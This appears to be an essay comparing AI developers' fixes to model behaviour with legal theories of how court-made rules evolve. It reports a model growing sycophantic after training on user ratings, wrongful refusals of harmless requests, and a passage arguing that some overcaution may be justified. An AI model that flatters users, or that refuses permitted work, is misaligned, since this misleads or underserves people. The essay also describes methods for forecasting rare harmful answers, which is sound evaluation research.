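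To train the model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This signal and other changes had each looked like an improvement on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

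The new model then went through several kinds of check:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, plus a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, and seemed to like it.
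- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

OpenAI went with the good numbers despite the testers' unease. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought this was the company's biggest mistake.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when the metrics look good.

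In the example of the million conversations, the developer undercounts wrongful refusals because few people report them. Flattery is a worse problem for a reporting system, because the person best placed to report it may enjoy it and give it a thumbs-up, so the developer counts a failure as a success. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't help, since the extra ratings would have the same bias.

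A few people who knew what good behaviour looked like were a better guide here than a much larger number of ratings. This doesn't show that testers' hunches should usually override ratings. The episode became famous because the testers were right, and companies have little reason to publish long accounts of cases where testers felt uneasy and the model turned out to be fine.

### How common is a failure?

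A developer can avoid some of these biases by checking a representative sample of conversations instead of waiting for reports. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on difficult conversations, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, the model broke the harassment policy in about 18% of them. But on a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's replies broke the policy, a rate roughly 300 times lower. OpenAI says that the difficult set doesn't represent average use and that the low estimate is experimental.

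A set of difficult cases might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on several releases in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, the researchers could compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use.

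One comparison of simulated conversations with difficult prompts covered kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulated conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. This is the most direct evidence available that the failures developers see can mislead them about ordinary use, although it covers only prohibited content, such as harassment, at a single company.

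For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although it usually did better on the rates that changed substantially. It predicted that the calculator trick would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real service. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data.

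Rare disasters are even harder to find, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of turning up in a random sample of a million. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to get round this by estimating the probability that each prompt draws a harmful answer, even if the model refuses almost every time. They then look at how that probability rises among the worst prompts.

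Suppose the worst 1% of prompts each draw a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 tries, and the worst 0.1% at least once in 100. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², so the exponent has halved. The method assumes it will keep halving each time the group of worst prompts becomes ten times smaller. The worst 0.01% should then draw a harmful answer at least once in 10 tries, and the worst 0.001% about once in three. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could predict that 100,000 prompts would probably include one that draws a harmful answer about a third of the time.

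The method assumes that −log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n, where Q(n) is the probability high enough that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds it. The researchers fit that line to the ten worst prompts in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

They tried it on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low in about a third of cases, while a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. In a smaller experiment with complete answers,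 they correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer, a large number of prompts can also make one likely. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will get one. A tester who tried any one of those prompts a hundred times would almost certainly see no harmful answer.

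An error by a factor of ten is large, but even a rough forecast may be useful to a developer who has seen no failures. The main weakness is the assumption that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, and that ordinary users may start using it in new ways as it becomes more capable.

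## Do bad legal rules get litigated away?

A skewed sample of disputes could still improve the law if bad rules cause more trouble than good ones and therefore come before judges more often. Judges would then have more chances to replace the bad rules, so the law could improve even if every judge decided by tossing a coin. If something similar happens with AI models, developers could fix whatever people complain about and still end up with good behaviour.

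Paul Rubin and George Priest published versions of this argument in the same journal in 1977. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic study of law, had proposed that common law was efficient because judges preferred efficient rules. Rubin and Priest wanted an explanation that would work even if judges had no such preference.

### Why a bad rule might reach court more often

Suppose a haulage company parks its lorries by the road at night, and a coach company's drivers sometimes run into them. Reflectors on the lorries would prevent the collisions and cost $40,000 over the coming years. Brighter headlights on the coaches would also prevent them but cost $100,000. The efficient rule would make the haulage company pay for collisions, so that it fits the reflectors. But the courts currently leave the coach company to bear its own losses, so it has to buy the headlights.

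The coach company would gain $100,000 if a judge reversed this rule, and the haulage company would lose $40,000. After the next collision, both put the chance of a reversal at 50%, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. The coach company wants at least $40,000 to settle, which is half of $100,000 minus its costs. The haulage company will pay at most $30,000, which is half of $40,000 plus its costs. They go to trial, and the bad rule is at risk. (The damage from the collision itself adds the same amount to both figures, so it makes no difference.)

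If the efficient rule were already in force, the haulage company would want it reversed. It would drop its challenge for $10,000, and the coach company would pay up to $60,000 to protect the rule, so they would settle and the rule would stay in force.

Rubin's version requires at least one company to care about future collisions, but Priest's works even if neither does. A bad rule leads to more harm, so more money is at stake in each dispute, and larger disputes are more likely to go to trial. If a trial adds $2,000 to the two sides' combined costs, sides whose estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by 15 percentage points will settle a dispute over $10,000 but go to trial over $20,000.

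However, a bad rule doesn't always lead to more trials. Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, compares a rule that makes injurers pay for accidents with a rule that doesn't. Injurers who don't have to pay take less care, so there are more accidents. But their victims' claims are also worth less, so a smaller share of them go to trial. If there are 1,000 accidents under the bad rule and 1% lead to a trial, judges hear 10 cases. If the better rule halves the number of accidents but 4% lead to a trial, judges hear 20, so the better rule is challenged twice as often. Miceli still finds some tendency towards efficiency, because trials are expensive, which makes a rule that causes many of them less efficient.

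### When only one side will be back in court

Rubin's argument predicts efficient rules only if both sides have a lasting interest in the rule. *Common Law and Statute Law* (Rubin, 1982) gives the example of car accidents. Most drivers have few accidents, but their insurers handle many. An insurer is as likely to represent the victim as the driver at fault, so it gains from whichever rule keeps the total cost down. When some American states replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, which pays victims whoever caused the accident, accident rates rose. Rubin notes that this doesn't prove the old law was efficient, but it suggests that one alternative was probably worse.

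If neither side expects another dispute, neither will pay to change the rule, so it stays as it is, good or bad. If only one side expects more disputes, the rule comes to favour that side whether or not this is efficient.

English nuisance law in the nineteenth century may be an example. Early in the century, disputes over pollution were mostly between landowners, any of whom might be the polluter next time. By the end of the century, the polluters were mostly industrial firms, each with much more at stake than any one neighbour, and the courts had come to favour them. Rubin allows that the change might have been efficient, since people may have been willing to put up with smoke in return for industry.

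Litigants who are often in court, known as repeat players, can influence the law by spending more on each case, waiting for one with especially favourable facts, and trying again if they lose. *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process* (Depoorter and Rubin, 2016) describes American injury lawyers as repeat players. Their clients may sue only once, but the lawyers gain year after year from larger awards and broader liability.

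The law can drift even without repeat players. Depoorter and Rubin also describe a model by Fon and Parisi in which plaintiffs know which judges are sympathetic and bring borderline claims only to them. Sympathetic judges then get far more chances to extend the law than sceptical judges get to restrict it. Later judges treat the accumulated rulings as the normal state of the law.

### Where the mix of rules settles

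Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser put the optimistic argument into mathematical form in 1980 and found that bad rules generally never disappear. *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules* (Miceli, 2010) simplifies their model to two rules.

A simple model has many places, each with either a good rule or a bad one. Each year, a good rule has a chance cG of being challenged in court, and a bad rule has a chance cB. If a bad rule is challenged, the judge corrects it with probability g. If a good rule is challenged, the judge replaces it with the bad one with probability m.

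Let x be the share of rules that are good. Each year, judges spoil a share x·cG·m of all the rules and correct a share (1 − x)·cB·g. The mix stops changing when these two are equal:

x·cG·m = (1 − x)·cB·g

Solving for x gives the share of good rules in the long run:

x = cB·g / (cB·g + cG·m)

Suppose litigants challenge 40% of bad rules and 10% of good rules, and judges decide each case by coin toss. The share of good rules settles at 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. If 80 of 100 rules are good, litigants challenge eight good rules and eight bad ones. Judges then make four of the good rules bad and four of the bad rules good. This is a steady state, in which the mix stays the same on average although individual rules keep changing.

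| Bad rules challenged (cB) | Good rules challenged (cG) | Challenged bad rules corrected (g) | Challenged good rules spoiled (m) | Good rules in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

If judges decide by coin toss and most challenges are to good rules, fewer than half the rules end up good. Many rules can stay good despite poor judging when most challenges are to bad ones. In the last row, half the rules are good even though judges are four times as likely to spoil a good rule as to correct a bad one. But bad rules disappear completely only if nobody ever challenges a good rule or judges never spoil one.

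Miceli uses the model to explain the history of American accident law. In the nineteenth century, courts largely replaced strict liability, under which people pay for any accident they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The historian Morton Horwitz argued that judges did this to protect young industries such as the railroads. That motive disappeared long ago, but negligence still governs most accidents. Miceli suggests that it survived because it is efficient and so faces fewer challenges. Negligence gives potential victims more reason to be careful than strict liability does, because they can't expect compensation from a careful driver. This is plausible, but Miceli doesn't count the challenges to either rule, so it isn't a test of the model.

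### Why precedent affects speed more than destination

A strong tradition of following precedent protects bad rules as much as good ones, so it doesn't change the long-run share of good rules. Suppose judges follow the existing rule 80% of the time, whatever they think of it, and otherwise behave as before. They then correct only a fifth as many bad rules and spoil only a fifth as many good ones. In the first row of the table, cB·g falls from 0.2 to 0.04 and cG·m falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The long-run share of good rules is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), which is still 80%.

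Reaching that point takes much longer when judges follow precedent, though. If every rule is bad at the start, 75% are good after ten years when judges ignore precedent, but only 32% when they follow it 80% of the time. If they always follow it, the rules never change.

This result assumes that litigants keep bringing the same challenges as before, and they might not. Zywicki, in *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law*, argues that interest groups will invest more in a favourable rule if they expect it to last longer. He attributes the common law's past efficiency partly to weak precedent and competition between courts. William Landes and Posner pointed out in 1979 that a failed challenge may also strengthen the old rule. People who dislike the rule may then stop challenging it. Either effect would change cB or cG, and therefore where the law ends up.

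### What the formula implies for AI fixes

For an AI model, a "rule" can be its usual response to one kind of request. A challenge is a report or test result that leads the developer to reconsider that response. Developers pay a lot of attention to how many failures they find (cB) and how many they fix (g). In the formula, it matters just as much how often somebody challenges good behaviour and the developer spoils it.

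In the invented example of a million conversations, users reported half of all harmful answers but only one in a thousand wrongful refusals. Suppose these are also the yearly chances that the developer reviews each kind of bad behaviour, and that it corrects half of the bad behaviours it reviews and spoils one in ten of the good ones.

If people complain about correct refusals as rarely as about wrongful ones, the model ends up behaving well on more than 99.9% of the kinds of request it should refuse. It can do much worse on harmless requests that look alarming, such as the novelist's scene about an old chemist. If a helpful answer to such a request has a 1% chance of being challenged by someone who thinks it is dangerous, the model ends up helping with only a third of these kinds of request, even though the developer is five times as likely to correct a bad behaviour as to spoil a good one.

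Users can challenge good behaviour without meaning to. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, a thumbs-down for an honest disagreement penalised the model for being honest.

Rubin's point about lasting interests may apply here. Professional testers come back for every release, while most people whose harmless requests are refused never report it. Fixes are therefore likely to drift towards what the testers care about, unless someone represents those users just as regularly.

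Like strong precedent in a court, changing a model less often slows the approach to the long-run share of good behaviours but doesn't change that share. Rerunning old tests and rejecting any update that breaks good behaviour raises the share, because it lowers m without lowering g. If this reduced m from 50% to 10% in the first row of the table, the share of good behaviours would rise from 80% to 95%.

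The formula leaves out that a fix can also change how the model responds to requests that nobody has challenged. If these changes spoiled another 5% of good behaviours every year, the 80% would fall to 67%. But training could repair bad behaviours that nobody had reported, which would raise the figure. Only experiments on models can show which effect is larger.

### Replacing a rule or adding an exception

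So far we have assumed that judges either keep a rule or replace it. In practice they often distinguish a precedent, which means keeping the old rule but adding a fact that limits where it applies. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) finds that distinguishing is much more likely than overruling to improve the law.

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses the example of a dog that bites someone while off its leash. Two facts matter: how aggressive the dog is, from 0 for a golden retriever to 1 for a pit bull, and how crowded the place is, from 0 for a forest to 1 for a playground. All combinations are equally common. The owner should pay if the two numbers add up to at least 1, so even a gentle dog should be on a leash in a playground, but a dog slightly less aggressive than a pit bull can run free in a forest.

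The first judge hears only about the dog's aggressiveness and rules that owners must pay if it is above 0.5. This rule gives the wrong answer in 25% of cases, because it excuses owners of fairly gentle dogs in crowded places and punishes owners of fairly aggressive dogs in empty ones.

A second judge can overrule this decision by choosing a different level of aggressiveness, or distinguish it by also considering crowding. Distinguishing it sets one crowding limit for gentle dogs and another for aggressive ones. An even-handed judge would make owners of gentle dogs pay only where crowding is above 0.75, and owners of aggressive dogs pay wherever it is above 0.25. The table shows how often the law would then be wrong, calculated from the model's formulas.

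| The second judge's attitude | Wrong answers after overruling | Wrong answers after distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes both kinds of error equally | 25% | 12.5% |
| Dislikes punishing owners wrongly three times as much as excusing them wrongly | 31% | 16% |
| Cares only about not punishing owners wrongly | 50% | 25% |

Distinguishing leaves half as many errors as overruling in every row, because the second judge has to build on what the first judge learned about dogs. Even the most biased judge in the table doesn't make the law less accurate. But all the remaining errors favour owners, which could make the law worse overall if loose dogs do more harm than unnecessary leashes.

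When a judge overrules a precedent, the new rule doesn't take any additional fact into account. If biased judges are as willing to overrule unbiased judges as unbiased judges are to overrule them, the law can swing back and forth indefinitely without improving on average. It can settle on the efficient rule if unbiased judges are more willing to overrule than biased ones and the biased ones aren't too extreme.

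When judges change the law by distinguishing cases, their biases tend to cancel out over many possible histories, while the facts they add to the rule remain. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo Theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that judges' eccentricities balance one another. The theorem holds if changing the law takes judges little effort. If it takes a lot, only judges who strongly dislike a precedent will bother to change it, and they may well be the most biased.

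Improvement on average falls far short of full efficiency, which in this model requires every judge to be unbiased, changes to be easy, and both kinds of error to be equally bad. The last condition matters because early decisions restrict later ones. Suppose it is three times as bad to excuse an owner wrongly as to punish one wrongly. A fair first judge who knows only about aggressiveness should then make owners pay when a dog's aggressiveness is above 0.25. Once a later judge takes crowds into account, dividing the dogs at 0.5 would have been better, but the precedent is already set. Even if both judges are fair, the errors do 25% more harm than under the best rule of this kind.

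A developer does something like distinguishing when it keeps the refusal to give the chemist's recipe but trains the model to help if the character only reminisces. The theory gives some reason to expect this to work better than switching between strict and lenient answers. However, Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that judges can add only facts that matter, and a developer can't be sure that a model will learn to respond only to such facts.

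### When the better-informed side shapes the rule

Careless doctors tend to settle malpractice claims, while careful ones are more willing to fight them. "Negligence" is vague until courts apply it to particular conduct, and if most of the doctors who reach judgment were careful, the rulings will mainly identify things that doctors are allowed to do. In *Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution*, Hylton (2005) suggests that this may be why courts now judge doctors mostly by the customs of their profession, a rule he considers probably efficient.

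He explains the railroads' success in the same way. A railroad knew better than an injured passenger whether it had been careless. If it settled when it was at fault and fought when it wasn't, it would have won most of its trials, and rulings in favour of railroads would have accumulated. The bias Horwitz saw in the results could then have arisen without any judge intending it.

Companies may win because they know more than their opponents or because they have more at stake, and one set of figures fits the first explanation better. Americans who sued over a faulty product won about 25% of the time when they brought an injury claim, such as one for negligent design or manufacture, and 57% of the time when they claimed a breach of contract. Manufacturers presumably have a lot at stake in both kinds of case, but knowing more about the product's design helps them less in a contract case, because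 both sides can read the contract. The figures don't directly show that the winners changed the law.

Better information on one side can also make the law worse. If local lawyers know a judge's prejudices and the other side doesn't, they can pursue the cases where those prejudices will help them, and the prejudices become part of the law. Hylton expects this to be temporary, because opponents who keep losing will learn what the prejudices are. But an out-of-state company that is rarely in that court may never find out.

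The malpractice example suggests that collections of AI failures contain too few examples of acceptable behaviour. When a careful doctor wins a case, the ruling adds an example of acceptable conduct to the law. A report of a harmful answer shows only what the model shouldn't do, so the developer has to find most of the acceptable borderline answers itself.

### Thirty-five years of one rule

Most of this literature is theory. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (2010), Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, two of whom had helped to develop the theories, tested whether a real rule converged. They read 461 decisions about the economic loss rule in construction disputes, made by American state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005.

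The economic loss rule limits claims under tort law, which covers wrongful injuries. Suppose a builder installs windows badly and rain gets in. The owner can sue in tort if the rain ruins the furniture, but not just for the cost of refitting the windows, because that loss is purely financial. The rule is probably efficient in construction, because owners and builders can agree in a contract who will pay for bad work, and they know their business better than a judge does.

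Nearly all states accept a few exceptions, such as fraud. Niblett and colleagues called other exceptions idiosyncratic if some courts accepted them and others rejected them in similar cases. For example, courts in Colorado let homeowners sue builders in tort for financial losses, but courts in Utah don't. If the law was converging on an efficient rule, idiosyncratic exceptions should have become rarer.

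Idiosyncratic exceptions to the legal rule became less common for about 25 years, and by the mid-1990s courts were applying them in only about 10% of cases. Then they became more common again. If the study had ended ten years earlier, the law would have appeared to have converged. The later rise is of borderline statistical significance and rests on fairly few decisions, since only 57 of the 461 applied such an exception. The rise is somewhat clearer if the count includes cases where a court accepted an exception in principle but found that it didn't fit the facts.

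Individual rules can keep changing in a steady state, so disagreement between states doesn't refute Miceli's formula. The reversal is harder to explain, because if the rates of challenge and correction are constant and similar to those in the table, the share of good rules moves towards its final level and reverses only by chance. Either the rates changed in the 1990s or the reversal was partly luck. Similarly, an AI developer can't assume that a failure rate that has fallen for several rounds of fixes will keep falling, because testers, users and the model can all change.

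Niblett and colleagues looked for an explanation and found only partial ones:

- Plaintiffs adapted. As courts rejected more negligence claims, plaintiffs alleged fraud and misrepresentation more often. This explains some of the rise in the widely accepted exceptions but not in the idiosyncratic ones, which other courts had already considered and rejected.
- Sympathy may have played a part. Courts applied idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of cases where a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, sued a strong defendant, and in 7% of cases where both sides were strong.
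- Experience helped, but not enough. States used these exceptions more in their first ten cases than in later ones. Yet since 1997, about three-quarters of the decisions applying them had come from states with at least ten cases.

Courts in New York made exceptions of any kind in 16% of cases, and courts in California did so in 53%. Neither economic growth, the way states choose their judges, nor the judges' politics explained the large differences between states.

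The selection of disputes for litigation probably doesn't explain the lack of convergence either. This study took the rule from the judges' written reasons, so it avoided inferring the law from who wins, which Priest and Klein's theory shows is risky. The dissents also make it hard to argue that every exception was efficient because of some detail the researchers missed. At least one judge dissented in 19% of the decisions that applied an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that applied a widely accepted one.

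Niblett and colleagues conclude that the law failed to converge mainly because courts kept distinguishing earlier cases. In the dog-bite model, distinguishing improves the law on average because each new fact is relevant. In the construction cases, courts in different states disagreed about whether the same fact mattered, and 35 years of litigation didn't settle the disagreement.

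## What goes wrong when a general rule is made from one unusual case?

In the models so far, a judge may be biased about dog owners in general but never feels sorry for one in particular, so it hardly matters which case the judge uses to make a rule. Lawyers have long believed that the particulars do matter, and they say that "hard cases make bad law."

*Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani, 2021) traces the saying to English cases of the early nineteenth century. In 1837 a man whose wealthy wife had left him told the courts he couldn't afford to support their children, and asked for money from her property. The law made the father solely responsible for supporting them while he was alive. A court in Dublin ruled for him anyway, so that the children wouldn't become destitute, but the House of Lords reversed the ruling. Lord Wynford agreed it was an extremely hard case but thought helping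 the father would make bad law.

The most-cited version of the saying "hard cases make bad law" comes from Oliver Wendell Holmes, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In *Northern Securities*, decided in 1904, Theodore Roosevelt's government challenged a merger of competing railroads that had created the largest company in the world. The majority held that mergers between direct competitors were always illegal. Holmes dissented, writing that "great cases, like hard cases, make bad law". He thought people called such cases great because they aroused strong feelings at the time, and that these feelings made judges bend settled principles.

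In a recent example, the actress Cindy Lee Garcia answered a casting call for a desert adventure film. The film turned out to be an attack on the prophet Muhammad, with insults dubbed over her lines, and she received death threats. She asked a court to make YouTube remove the trailer, arguing that she owned the copyright in her brief performance. Under normal copyright law she had almost no chance, because a film would be very hard to distribute if everyone who appeared in it owned the copyright in their own performance. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled for her in 2014, but a larger group of judges on the same court reversed the decision the next year.

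### Why the case in court looks typical

Holmes worried about exceptional cases and thought that making law from ordinary ones was a strength of the common law. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), Schauer argued that ordinary cases can mislead judges too. A judge who makes a rule has to imagine all the future disputes it will cover, and the dispute in the courtroom is likely to dominate what the judge imagines.

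Schauer based this on well-known findings in psychology. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, so they overestimate the risk of a hurricane if there was one last week. The first example they consider also pulls their later estimates towards it, even when they have been warned about this effect. They also tend to look in other examples for the features that stood out in the first. A judge must also decide the case, and people concentrating on a task often miss things in plain view.

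One of Schauer's examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama official had won $500,000 from the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained some trivial errors. To protect the civil rights movement from such lawsuits, the Supreme Court ruled that public officials can win a libel case only if the publisher knew that the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule also applies when a newspaper wrongly accuses a mayor of stealing, which is a much more typical dispute. Forty years later, no other country had adopted it. Schauer argues that the justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had been thinking about libel in general, though he doesn't say that the one they wrote is wrong.

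Schauer picked the examples, and he admits that they may be as unrepresentative as the cases he complains about. They show that the distortion can happen but not how often it does. An experiment by Holyoak and Simon, described in Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, comes closer to testing the idea. Participants decided whether someone was liable for a defamatory message on an internet bulletin board, which depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Those who had read good things about the defendant's character tended to find for the defendant, and they also changed their minds about whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Sympathy for one person had altered their view of a general question, although they weren't judges and weren't making law.

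The same bias can affect how judges revise a rule. A rule that gives the right answer 99% of the time is usually a good one, but judges who see only the other 1% may conclude that it needs changing. Schauer also argues that courts are slow to correct real mistakes, because once a bad rule is clear, the people it disfavours expect to lose, so they settle or never sue.

This second argument conflicts with Rubin's view that bad rules attract lawsuits, and which is right depends partly on how likely a reversal is. In the earlier example of the lorries and coaches, both companies put the chance of a reversal at 50% and went to trial. If the chance were 10%, the coach company's expected gain of $10,000 would only just cover its legal costs. It would accept any payment to settle, and the haulage company would pay up to $14,000, so they would settle and the bad rule would stay in place.

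### Rules made after notorious events

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *The Trouble with Cases* that legislators and regulators often make the same mistake as courts because, although they don't have to decide a particular case, a notorious event can take its place. One sign of this is the number of American laws named after victims, such as Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with the local authorities.

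Cases that reach an appeal court are also likely to be unusual, because the losing side accepts most ordinary verdicts. A tobacco company might settle two dozen claims and accept the verdict in a dozen more, then appeal only the verdict for a smoker who had ignored especially obvious warnings. The court would then base its rule on that smoker's case.

A single case can change behaviour even if nobody makes a rule from it. After a jury made a large award against McDonald's over a spilled cup of very hot coffee, other restaurants heard about the award but not about the claims that courts had dismissed, or the billions of cups that hurt nobody. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler all over America, though they have no measurements. They consider this kind of caution more serious when it stops a surgeon from attempting a risky operation that could save a life. However, they accept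 that regulating ordinary behaviour too strictly can be sensible if nothing else will prevent a rare disaster. A developer could give the same reason for making a model too cautious in ordinary conversations, if nothing else would stop it from giving someone a recipe for poison gas.

Rachlinski agrees that single cases mislead judges but thinks rules made in advance can be worse. In the late 1970s, barrels of chemical waste began leaking into the gardens and basements of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls. Congress responded with a law that made companies and landowners pay to clean up abandoned waste sites, however careful they had been. The law suited Love Canal, where many families lived on top of the waste and the company that had dumped it could afford to pay. At many other sites, some of the companies responsible had gone bankrupt and the rest had to pay the bankrupt companies'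 share, or the law required an expensive cleanup of land where nobody lived.

Rachlinski compares this to overfitting in statistics, where a formula matches the data it was built from so closely that it predicts new data badly. Statisticians have standard ways to check a formula's fit, but legislators have no established test of how well a law fits the wider problem.

Courts have some protection against making bad rules from unusual cases. They can usually only award money or order one party to stop doing something, so a single mistake does limited damage. Appeal judges read a transcript instead of facing a grieving family, so sympathy is less likely to sway them. Other courts will see the same problem from another side. One judge may hear a borrower complain about a credit card's misleading introductory rate, and another may hear the card company demand payment from a borrower who agreed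 to that rate. The US Supreme Court has less of this protection because no court ranks above it or beside it.

Sherwin adds in *Judges as Rulemakers* that traditional legal method makes judges look at more than one case. A judge who has to search for precedents will usually find at least one dispute in which the existing rule worked well, and may then be less eager to change it. Looking for analogies has a similar effect and also keeps new rules narrow. In one American dispute, the entrance to a cave was on one person's land but part of the cave lay under a neighbour's. Sherwin imagines a judge comparing the cave with minerals, which belong to whoever owns the surface above them. The judge then needs to decide only that caves are like minerals, without settling larger questions about property.

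Sherwin considers this only a partial remedy. Old decisions can be wrong, and judges who follow them repeat their mistakes. It also requires judges to follow precedent without much thought, since a judge who is sure a precedent is wrong has little reason to obey it. Nobody in this exchange measured how often courts or legislatures make bad rules, so we can't tell from it which does better.

### When a court bends a rule

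In Shahshahani's model, the court knows which rule is best but sometimes departs from it because it also cares about the people in the case. The model leaves out mistakes about what is typical.

Suppose a court has to decide how late the rent can be, from 0 to 100 days, before a landlord may evict a tenant. Ideally, a tenant would stay if her hardship, scored from 0 to 100, is higher than the number of days she is late. But the court can't put hardship into the rule, perhaps because it is too hard to prove. If all combinations of lateness and hardship are equally common, the best limit is 50 days, which gives the wrong result in 25% of cases.

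Now a tenant comes to court who is 60 days late because she has been in hospital, with a hardship score of 90. She ought to stay, but the 50-day limit would evict her. The court can save her only by raising the limit to 60 days for everybody, unless it has a way to help one person without making a new rule. The court's satisfaction with its decision is:

U = −|r − H| + e·1{d = dH}

The first part is the harm done by a bad rule, where r is the limit the court announces and H is the best limit. The second part is the benefit of treating this tenant correctly. In it, 1{d = dH} equals 1 if the result of the case, d, matches the right result, dH, and 0 if it doesn't. The importance of the case is e, measured here as the number of days the court would move the limit to get the right result. The court keeps the tenant in her home if e is more than 10.

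The court may also lower the limit, for example to 40 days so that it can evict a tenant who is 40 days late and spent the rent on a holiday. If the court could include hardship in the rule, it would never have to distort the rule, because the best rule would also give the right result in each case.

The table shows what happens to tenants more than 50 days late, assuming importance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. The last column shows the result if the court has moved the limit.

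| Days late | Chance that the 50-day limit gives the wrong result | Chance that the case is important enough | Chance that the limit moves | Size of the move | Wrong results under the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45% | 90% | 41% | 5 days | 25.3% |
| 60 | 40% | 80% | 32% | 10 days | 26% |
| 75 | 25% | 50% | 13% | 25 days | 31% |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 40 days | 41% |

Close cases lead the court to change the rule more often, for two reasons. A tenant who is 55 days late needs only moderate hardship to deserve to stay, while one who is 90 days late needs to be desperate. The court also has to move the limit by only 5 days to let the first tenant stay, so it will do so even if the case isn't very important. But because the limit moves only a little, each close case changes the rule less.

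In this model, Holmes was right about great cases, since the court is more likely to bend the rule in a more important case. But importance doesn't affect how far the limit moves for a given tenant, because the court moves it only as far as it has to.

If the case is random, the limit moves one time in six, by 12.5 days on average, so the expected distortion is about 2 days, or exactly 1/48 of the scale. This average is small, but some of the resulting rules are very bad. Moving the limit by 10 days adds 1 percentage point of wrong results, and moving it by 40 days adds 16. By this measure, cases about 25 days from the limit do the most damage overall, because they are common enough to matter and move the limit fairly far.

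The model assumes that hardship can never be part of the rule and that later judges can't undo the change. But hardship sometimes reveals a fact that the law should have taken into account. In 1842 an English court refused to compensate an injured coach driver because the supplier of the defective coach owed a duty only to the person who had ordered it. One judge warned that hard cases make bad law. Courts in America and Britain eventually abandoned that rule about the supplier's duty, and few people today would say that sympathy for the driver would have led to a bad rule.

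### When somebody picks the case

Shahshahani next adds an impact litigator, a lawyer who cares only about the rule and not which client wins. Campaigning groups employ such lawyers. This one sees a random case and can bring it or pass. If she passes, the rule comes from the next random case.

Suppose a litigator thinks landlords shouldn't be able to evict anyone until the rent is 100 days late. She turns down every case that would lower the limit and brings every case that would raise it. She also brings the cases that would leave the limit at 50, because the next case is as likely to lower it as to raise it. By the model's formulas, the limit ends up an average of 1.2 days from the best one, compared with 2.1 days if nobody selects the cases. A litigator who shared the court's view would reduce the average distance to 0.3 days.

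Even an extreme litigator improves the rule, because half of the bad rules are also bad from her point of view and she prevents most of those. But the remaining errors mostly favour tenants. A landlord might reasonably prefer larger errors that were equally likely to favour either side.

If she can pass on more cases, the outcome depends on what she wants. Shahshahani studies this with a simpler model in which each case sets the limit at its own number of days, so choosing cases at random gives a limit that is off by 25 days on average. The table shows the average error in days, calculated from this model.

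| The limit she wants | No litigator | One pass | Two passes | Unlimited passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 days | 25 | 22.9 | 21.7 | 20 |
| 74 days | 25 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 24 |
| 80 days | 25 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 30 |
| 100 days | 25 | 25 | 27.3 | 50 |

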